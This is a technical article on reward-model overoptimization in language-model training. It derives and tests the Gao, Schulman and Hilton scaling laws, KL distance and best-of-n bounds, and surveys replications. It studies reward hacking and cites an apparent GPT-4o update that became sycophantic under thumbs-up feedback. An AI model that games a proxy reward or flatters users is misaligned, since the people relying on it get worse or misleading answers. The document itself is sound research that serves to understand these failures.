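# Deriving reward-overoptimization curves from theory and checking them against fitted scaling laws

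## The problem and the ideas it needs

Reward overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train or steer a language model with an automatic score that estimates the quality of its responses imperfectly. As the model shifts towards high-scoring responses, the score keeps rising, but the actual quality rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and fitted short formulas to it. These formulas describe the curve but don't explain it. A derivation would start from assumptions about the score and its errors and arrive at a curve with the same shape.

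The pattern is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The adage is qualitative, so it doesn't determine where the peak lies, how steep the fall is, or whether a better score would delay it.

### Reward models, gold and proxy

The score comes from a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The annotator chooses a response about how the atmosphere scatters short wavelengths and rejects a vague one that says the reason is "basically just physics".

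The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that annotators actually made come out as probable. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and researchers can put the zero point where they like. Gao and colleagues put it at the average reward of the language model before optimization, so that their curves start from zero.

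That starting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, the actions are the possible responses to a prompt.

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of a curve, so experiments replace the humans with a large, fixed reward model. This gold model's score, the gold reward, stands for true quality. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and a second, usually smaller, reward model learns from those labels. The second model's score is the proxy reward. The optimization uses only the proxy reward, and researchers compute the gold reward separately to see how quality changed. The reward error of a response is its proxy reward minus its gold reward. Overoptimization is the regime in which more optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

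Overoptimization differs from overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert points out that under overoptimization the proxy reward rises on fresh examples too, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. His real-world example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model would endorse nearly anything a user said. The training had included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and test users preferred it.

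### Two ways of optimizing

Best-of-n is the simpler method. For each prompt, the reference policy produces n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. The method doesn't retrain the language model, so it can only choose among responses the reference policy already produces. A larger n optimizes the proxy reward more strongly. With n = 100, the chosen response is in the top 1% of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

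The gold reward of best-of-n depends on the gold rewards of the responses that the proxy ranks highest. The conditional gold curve plots the average gold reward of the reference policy's responses at each quantile of proxy reward. If the curve rises all the way to the highest quantile, increasing n always raises the gold reward. If it bends down near the end, a large enough n puts most of the weight on the falling part, and the gold reward drops.

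Theorists often start instead from an in-distribution error bound, which limits the reward model's average error on responses from the distribution that supplied its training data. If that distribution is the reference policy, the 1% of responses that the reward model scores highest get only 1% of the weight in that average, but best-of-100 sampling picks one of them 63% of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's own weights. In each of many rounds, the model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the reference policy, so they need a way to measure that drift.

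### KL distance and its square root

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy π from the reference policy π₀, or KL distance for short:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

with the sum running over all responses y. Experiments then average over prompts. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each of them 50%, and the optimized policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The KL distance is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A policy that always answered A would lie ln 2 = 0.693 nats away.

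Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. A true distance would be the same in both directions, which is why Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, treats "KL distance" as a colloquial name. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers sample responses from the optimized policy, compute the log-probability of each one under both policies, and average the difference.

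Researchers usually plot rewards against d, the square root of the KL distance. The two-response example shows why. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. Moving A's probability from 50% to 51% gives a KL distance of 0.0002 nats, and moving it from 50% to 52% gives 0.0008. The second change doubles the gain in average reward and quadruples the KL distance, but it only doubles d, so the gain is 0.707 times d in both cases.

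*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument. Suppose the new probability of each response is the old one, π₀(y), plus a small change δ(y). The changes sum to zero, so the first-order term in the KL distance cancels, leaving approximately ½ Σ δ(y)²/π₀(y), which is quadratic in the change. The average reward changes by Σ δ(y) r(y), which is linear in it. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to d, the square root of the KL distance, unless the starting policy is at an extremum of the reward, which there is no reason to expect before optimization. The argument holds only for small changes. In the example, the policy that answers A 90% of the time gains 0.4 where the straight line would give 0.429, and the policy that always answers A gains 0.5 where the line would give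 0.589.

KL distance measures how much the policy has changed, whether or not the change is useful. If a prompt has two equally good responses, shifting probability from one to the other adds KL distance without changing the average reward. Two methods can therefore reach the same KL distance with very different gains in reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it works well as the horizontal axis for any single method.

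The penalized objective in reinforcement learning is the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL distance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write β for this coefficient, a letter that the fitted laws use for something else.) The policy that maximizes the objective has an exact form,

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r̂(y)/λ) / Z,

where r̂ is the proxy reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This reweighting is exponential tilting. With proxy rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, a λ of 0.455 makes A nine times as likely as B, which is the 90/10 policy again. Lowering λ from a large value towards zero tilts harder and harder, and so traces out a whole curve of rewards against d.

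Actual training only approximates the tilted policy. Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for training agents omit the KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs. In such cases researchers measure the KL distance, but nothing in the objective limits it.

### How fast extreme values become rare

The tilting formula works only if the constant Z, the average of e^(r̂/λ) over the reference policy's responses, is finite. This requires very high proxy rewards to be rare enough. More generally, optimization favors responses in the upper tail of the proxy reward's distribution, meaning its high-reward end, so its effect depends on how quickly probability falls there as the reward increases.

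An exponential tail shrinks like e^(−cx) for some positive c, so every further step of a given size cuts the chance of a more extreme value by the same factor. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, however small c is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a formal definition in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. All other distributions, including the exponential, are light-tailed. Sub-Gaussian distributions are light-tailed distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of a stated scale σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a definition in which a variable X is sub-Gaussian if the logarithm of the average of e^(t(X − mean)) is at most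 t²σ²/2 for every t. The chance of exceeding the mean by x is then at most e^(−x²/(2σ²)). Any reward with a fixed minimum and maximum is sub-Gaussian, with a σ no larger than half the range.

Three distributions of roughly similar spread show how much the tail matters:

| Chance of a value above | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (sub-Gaussian) | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 3.6 × 10⁸⁸ |
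| Exponential, e^(−x) | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Heavy-tailed, 1/x³ | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

At 5 the exponential and the heavy tail are so close that a sample of a few hundred responses would hardly separate them. At 20 they differ by a factor of about 60,000. In tilting, a normal proxy reward gives a finite Z for every λ, while an exponential one gives a finite Z only if λ is greater than 1. With the heavy tail, Z is infinite for every λ, so no tilted policy exists.

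No real reward model has a strictly heavy-tailed reward, because its inputs are texts of limited length, so there are finitely many of them and one must have the highest reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

### What a derivation has to deliver

The fitted curves set five tasks, given here in rising order of difficulty.

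1. The initial rise. The gold reward has to go up from zero as d grows. The small-change argument already yields a straight line in d for any reward that the optimization moves in the right direction at the start, so success here is weak evidence for a theory.
2. The existence of a peak. An imperfect proxy could just as well produce a gold reward that rises ever more slowly, or one that levels off. A theory needs an assumption about reward errors that rules out both.
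3. The decline. Past the peak the gold reward has to keep falling over the range that experiments cover. A full account would also settle whether it later levels off, returns to the reference policy's average or drops below it.
4. The exact formula. The fitted laws are d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning. A derivation should produce both, and the difference between them should follow from how the two methods work, without a fresh assumption for each.
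5. The coefficients. The numbers α and β change with the size of the proxy model and with the amount of preference data. To derive that, a theory has to cover learning as well as optimization: how large the errors of a reward model of a given size are after a given number of comparisons, and on which responses they fall.

The fourth task is much harder than the third. The curves d(1 − d) and d·e^(−d) both rise from zero, peak and decline, so a theory that predicts only this general shape does not distinguish between them.

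Much of the available theory gives upper bounds on the curve, which don't predict the reward that a particular method reaches at each d when it optimizes a particular proxy. In the two-response example, no policy can gain more than 0.707 times d. The 90/10 policy gains 0.4, against a limit of 0.429. The policy that gives A 10% and B 90% has the same KL distance of 0.368 nats, and therefore the same limit, but its average reward falls by 0.4. The bound holds for both policies, so it doesn't show whether reward will rise or fall at that distance.

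An estimate and an upper bound are easy to confuse here because the straight line in d has served as both. Bai and colleagues first proposed it as a rough rule for how far a policy must move to reach a given reward, and then, more speculatively, as an upper bound. Mroueh derives upper bounds of this form from sub-Gaussian tails. But an upper bound that keeps rising is compatible with a gold reward that rises, stays flat or collapses. The bound could force a decline only if it fell below a level that the gold reward had already reached.

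An upper bound is more informative when a known policy comes close to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) pairs an upper bound with a construction whose gain grows at nearly the same rate. This shows that the bound is close to the best possible under the stated assumptions. The bound still doesn't predict the gain for an arbitrary reward model, because the proof uses comparisons, a reference policy and a proxy chosen to make the construction work.

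## Measuring and fitting the gold-reward curve

Both fitted laws come from one set of experiments that Gao and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. Several groups have since repeated the setup with other models. Most reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward but did not refit the laws, and some saw no fall in some of their runs.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues took their setting from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The reference policy was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to imitate human demonstrations, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. It generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers held out 10% for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.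 They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

The labels were deterministic, so the response with the higher gold reward always counted as preferred, however small its lead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a lead of 0.1 points should win only about 52% of the time, but drawing labels at random with these probabilities gave noisier results. Deterministic labels don't record how large the lead was, so a proxy trained on them puts its scores on the wrong scale. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that brought its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's. They also divided the gold rewards by their standard deviation, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. They made both adjustments after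 the experiments, and neither changes which response best-of-n picks.

Drawing fresh responses for every value of n would waste most of them. The researchers instead drew one large pool of N responses per prompt and averaged over all its subsets of size n. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write out the formula for this estimator. Sort the pool by proxy reward, lowest first. The response in position i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, so its gold reward gets the weight

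C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a pool of four, best-of-2 gives the responses weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is unbiased, and one pool serves for every n up to N. However, the top response has a weight of n/N, so at the far end of the curve each prompt contributes a single response. Neighbouring points also share nearly all their data, which makes the curve look smooth even where the sampling error is large.

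The gold reward rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts, and single prompts don't follow that curve. For example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among n responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it chose "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55.

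For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in many small steps, and recorded gold reward and KL distance during training. In runs with a KL penalty, a stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but didn't measurably change the gold reward at any given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

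### The two laws and their peaks

With d for the square root of the KL distance, the laws for the gold reward R are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

with separate values of α and β for each method. Multiplying out the best-of-n law gives α√KL − β·KL, a gain that grows with the square root of the KL distance minus a loss that grows with the KL distance itself.

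Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (In one caption, Gao and colleagues give α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracket in the law equals β there, so the peak's height is β exp(α/β − 1).

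With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and the gold reward is 1.25. The standard best-of-n formula, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, puts this peak at n ≈ 1,400.

The same coefficients in the reinforcement-learning law would put the peak at d = e⁴ ≈ 55, or about 3,000 nats, so values of α and β from one law can't be used in the other. The exponential also makes the position of the reinforcement-learning peak very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats but raises its height only from 1.36 to 1.79.

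### Choosing and testing the formulas

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying out candidates on their curves. The slope of the logarithmic law grows without limit as d approaches zero, whereas the argument from small changes to the policy gives a finite slope there. The researchers note that the law probably fails near the origin, and they tried two replacements with a finite slope. The first, d(α − β ln(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse, and replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third parameter. The second, a power law d(α − βd^γ), also has a third parameter, and its best fits had small values of γ.

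As γ goes to zero, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches ln d, so the power law turns into the logarithmic law with rescaled coefficients. With γ = 1 it is the best-of-n law. Both laws therefore belong to one family, and the two methods differ in the exponent γ, which is 1 for best-of-n and close to 0 for reinforcement learning. A derivation of the exact formulas has to produce that exponent.

The defect at the origin matters when developers split the optimization into rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law implies if α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds gives

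k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

a bonus of βd ln k over a single round. The bonus grows forever with k, because every round starts again on the steep part of the curve, so the researchers expected the result to break down at some k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds against a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. The formula does have diminishing returns (the third round adds 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd), but it doesn't level off.

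Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n law more strictly than the reinforcement learning law. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new points agreed with the formula. The extrapolation was shorter than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence, rose only from 2.43 to 3.16. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the whole curves when they chose the form of the law.

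In best-of-n, α and β change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one α fits all proxy sizes and only β changes. This gives the fitted formulas some support, because a family of curves with a shared α and a smooth trend in β is less likely to fit by accident than a single curve with two free parameters. Under both methods, larger proxies have a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak if α stays the same. Training the proxy on more comparisons also improved the gold reward, but its effect on the coefficients was less regular. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

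Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward but report no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. For best-of-n, a straight line in d fits badly, although it looks right, because the measured curve bends slightly downwards. Under both methods, formulas fitted at short distances gave proxy rewards that were too low at longer ones, where growth seemed to become roughly linear in d. A derivation usually works out the proxy reward first and then how much of it is real, so only its second step can be checked against a fitted law.

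### Below the starting value

Gold reward can peak and then fall without leaving the policy worse than it started. Gao and colleagues describe a gold reward that rises and then falls, but they don't state whether it ended below zero, the reference policy's average.

Under the best-of-n law, gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and four times its KL distance. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, this happens at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. The experiment stops at d = 3.16, so the curve reaches zero within that range only if it peaks by d = 1.58 (about n = 32). Under the reinforcement-learning law, gold reward crosses zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak's d and 7.4 times its KL distance. Such distances are easier to reach because reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n.

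Under both formulas, the gold reward keeps falling without limit after it passes zero, and Gao and colleagues accept an unbounded loss as the limiting case. The loss can't be unbounded, because a fixed gold model has a lowest score, so the laws must fail somewhere beyond the data. A derivation must therefore reproduce the fall from the peak, but the drop below zero is an extrapolation that needs separate evidence.

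When answers can be checked, correctness can take the place of a gold model. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 256 language-model answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When one reward model scored the answers without seeing the questions, correctness under best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The 1% of answers it ranked highest were correct about 3 percentage points less often than the average answer, so a reward model's top-ranked answers can be worse than random picks, at least if the model lacks essential information.

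### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the setup from open models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. PPO produced the familiar rise and fall in gold reward. For best-of-n they went up to n = 12,500, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, and still struggled to see a decline until they flipped 25% of the training labels. They chose that rate to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They also trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

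The same group then optimized against all five proxies at once. Two conservative rules, taking the lowest of the five rewards or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among them, removed the decline under best-of-n. Under PPO, these rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also found the hump-shaped curve under PPO, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from another model family.

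The plain average of log-probability differences is a noisy estimate of the KL distance on the horizontal axis and can be negative in a finite sample, so Coste and colleagues averaged half the squared difference for PPO. The two quantities agree only for small changes in the policy. For the 90/10 policy from the two-response example, half the average squared difference is 0.285, while the KL distance is 0.368 nats. Errors like this in measuring d can change the shape of a law written in terms of d.

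Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, refitted the logarithmic law using direct alignment methods. These methods train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no separate proxy to optimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset, and the resulting win rates served as the gold reward. The logarithmic law had half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n law apart from a possible constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm that d is a good horizontal variable but don't settle which of the two laws is better. The evaluation used 256 prompts,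 so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish curves of similar shape.

*RePO* (2025), which introduces another direct method, keeps Gao and colleagues' approach but replaces d with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses during training. Because the formula works with either variable, it gives little support to any theory in which KL distance plays a special role.

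Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that write out a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one. They trained policies on these verdicts and used a gold model with 32 billion parameters to rate the policies' progress on the Elo scale. Across eight matched settings, the policies finished an average of 60 points below their peak with reward models that answered directly and 130 points below it with those that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one in 59% and 68% of comparisons, respectively. Part of each drop is a selection effect, since the peak is the highest of up to 47 noisy ratings and the final rating can't exceed it. The stored KL values had already been smoothed, so the researchers didn't use them to establish a quantitative relation.

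Failures to find a decline are common enough to matter:

- Among the models that Rafailov and colleagues trained, the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method whose loss function aims at a fixed margin between the two responses.
- In several runs by Raychev and colleagues, the gold rating was highest at or near the last measurement.
- Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline on two sets of mathematics problems when four reward models saw both question and answer. They also tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public pools of responses. Declines were rare there, and all of them occurred in code generation.

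Some of these results may only reflect how far the experiments went. The best-of-n studies compare as follows:

| Best-of-n experiment | Standard of quality | Largest n | KL distance (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B reward model | 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.83 |
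| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Correctness | 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 |
| Gui and colleagues, public pools | Correctness | 32 | 2.5 | 1.58 |

A curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at d = 2.5. It would still be rising at the end of both experiments by Gui and colleagues, and at n = 12,500 it would be less than 3% below its peak. The absence of a decline in such cases is therefore not evidence against the best-of-n law, though it does show that a theory predicting early collapse for every imperfect proxy is wrong.

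### Fitting two parameters over a short range

A short range also makes it hard to tell which formula is right. Suppose the true curve is d(1 − 0.2d) and we compare it with two alternatives from n = 2 to n = 1,000. The first is 1.5(1 − e^(−d/1.3)), which keeps rising toward 1.5 without reaching it. The second is the logarithmic law fitted to the true curve by least squares, with α = 0.80 and β = 0.293.

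| Gold reward at n = | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d(1 − 0.2d) | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 1.5(1 − e^(−d/1.3)) | 0.90 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| d(0.80 − 0.293 ln d) | 0.89 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

Up to n = 1,000, the levelling curve stays within about 0.03 of the true one and the logarithmic curve within about 0.06, so we couldn't tell the three apart from measurements with errors that large. Yet the true curve peaks at 6.25 nats, the logarithmic curve peaks beyond 30, and the levelling curve never peaks. At n = 60,000 they differ by 0.2 or more. In a case like this, Gao and colleagues' extension to 60,000 samples would have exposed a wrong formula, so its success is more informative than how closely the formula fit the original data.

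The difficulty is worse near a peak, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola around its maximum. Two free parameters are enough to match a peak's position and height, so only the curve's shape away from the peak tests the formula.

*Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), a paper from another field, shows the same thing with real fits. It tested five formulas on a curve plotted against the size σ of prediction errors. For σ between 0 and 3, the fitted power law had an exponent of 0.97, which is almost a straight line. Formulas that level off fitted better, but one of them had a fitted characteristic scale of 8.3, far outside the data. With σ extended to 20, the straight line had 30 times the error of the best fit, and the characteristic scale fell to 3.95. The short range had made the curve look almost straight and roughly doubled the estimated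 scale at which it levels off.

Even in simulations where the gold reward is known to decline eventually, the tested range of n can be too small to show it. Gui and colleagues added random errors to bounded gold rewards, choosing heavy-tailed error distributions for which the gold reward under best-of-n must eventually fall back to the reference policy's average. The gold reward had clearly fallen by n = 512 with the heaviest tails, but was still rising at that point with the mildest. They conclude that no finite pool of responses can guarantee that the curve keeps rising when n exceeds the size of the pool.

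A high R², the share of variation that a fit accounts for, doesn't settle such cases either. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak against the number M of training comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) gave an R² of 0.992 and log M gave 0.990. With noisy labels, log M fitted better, with an R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for √(log M).

Both fitted laws also assume that the curve turns only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theorem that, under best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded, non-negative gold reward either changes in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is too strong as stated, because best-of-n sampling alone doesn't guarantee a single peak. Suppose a response at proxy-reward quantile u has gold reward u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never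 negative. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the average gold reward rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 30, and rises again to 0.58 at n = 100. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the best-of-n curve can't have more turns than the conditional gold curve.

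## Computing the KL distance of best-of-n

Researchers usually compute the KL distance of best-of-n sampling from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, rather than measuring it. The formula gives the same value for every prompt, reference policy and reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used it as an exact value, as did Gao and colleagues for their best-of-n curves. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that it is only an upper bound. The true distance can be far smaller, and an error in the distance can change the coefficients of any law written in terms of it.

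### Deriving the formula

For a given prompt, we define u for each response as the probability that the reference policy produces a response with the same or lower proxy reward. We assume for now that no two responses have the same reward and that each has a negligible probability. Then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when responses are drawn from the reference policy. Because each response has a different u, the KL distance between two policies is the same whether we compute it over responses or over u.

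Best-of-n makes n draws and keeps the one with the largest u. The largest draw lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n u^(n−1), compared with a density of 1 under the reference policy, and the KL distance is

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) ln u du.

Integrating by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

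The KL distance is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers an intuition for the ln n term. A policy that kept sampling until it got a response from the top 1/n would lie exactly ln n nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n does roughly this, but it sometimes returns a response from lower down, which reduces the distance by up to one nat. Because the distance grows logarithmically, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples.

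### Why it is only an upper bound

In a real language model, each response has some positive probability, so it occupies an interval of u, from a to b, whose width b − a is that probability. Best-of-n returns the response when the largest draw falls in the interval, which happens with probability b^n − a^n. The response therefore contributes

(b^n − a^n) ln((b^n − a^n)/(b − a))

to the true KL distance. The integral gives a different amount, because the density n u^(n−1) rises from a to b, as if the interval held many responses and the upper ones won more often. The function x ln x is convex, so its average over the interval is at least its value at the average density. The integral is thus too large, or at best exact, on every interval, and the sum over all responses can't exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n.

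Beirami and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). The true KL distance is

ln 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

This never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the distance of a policy that always gives the better response, while the formula grows without limit. The same calculation for larger sets of equally likely responses shows where the formula starts to fail:

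| KL distance in nats | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.64 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 10.00 |
| 2 equally likely responses | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 equally likely responses | 0.64 | 3.57 | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| 1 million equally likely responses | 0.64 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

With 100 possible responses, the formula overestimates the KL distance by only 0.04 nats at n = 100. As n increases further, the true distance soon stops growing.

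### How large the gap can be

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true distance by at most 2n(n − 1) Σ π₀(y)². The sum is the probability that two draws from the reference policy are identical, so the bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n samples. The sum is at most δ, the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1.

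That condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For a million equally likely responses and n = 60,000, it allows an error of 7,200 nats, while the actual error is about 0.00015. In their conclusion, Beirami and colleagues give a looser rule of thumb: n times the probability of the chosen response should be small, which means that response is unlikely to appear more than once in the sample. Repeats among low-ranked responses have little effect because best-of-n almost never returns them.

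They also prove a lower bound on the gap. Let p be the reference policy's probability of the response with the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the gap grows at least as fast as ln(np), to leading order, because best-of-n ends up returning that response almost every time, and a policy that always returns it has a KL distance of only ln(1/p) nats from the reference policy. For p = 1%, the KL distance approaches 4.61 nats, but the formula exceeds that value before n = 300.

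The true distance can't exceed this limit at a smaller n either. This follows from a theorem about soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with weights proportional to e^(r̂/λ). *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the KL distance of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the exponentially tilted policy with the same λ. As λ goes to zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, and the tilted policy becomes one that always returns the top response.

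### A proof that allows ties

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that every response has a different reward. Mroueh drops this assumption by starting from exponential random variables, which exceed x with probability e^(−x). An increasing function can give such a variable the same distribution as the proxy reward. Because the function preserves order, it also turns the largest of n exponential draws into the highest of n rewards. The largest exponential draw has density n(1 − e^(−x))^(n−1) e^(−x). Substituting u = 1 − e^(−x) into its KL distance from a single draw gives the integral above, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

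The rest of the proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same, possibly random, function to two random variables can't increase the KL distance between them. Mroueh applies it first to the step from exponentials to rewards, and then to the step from rewards back to responses. The second step assumes that, given the reward, best-of-n and the reference policy choose among the tied responses with the same probabilities. This holds if best-of-n breaks ties between candidates at random.

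Equality holds if each reward belongs to a single response and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with finitely many possible responses can't meet this condition exactly, but it can come very close. Ties in reward can make the formula badly wrong even when no response repeats. For example, if the proxy is a pass/fail test that half of the responses pass, best-of-n can do no more than choose a passing response, so its KL distance stays below ln 2. Coarsely rounded reward model scores cause a milder version of the same problem.

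Later theoretical work has adopted the inequality. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for instance, uses the formula only as an upper bound when comparing best-of-n with KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

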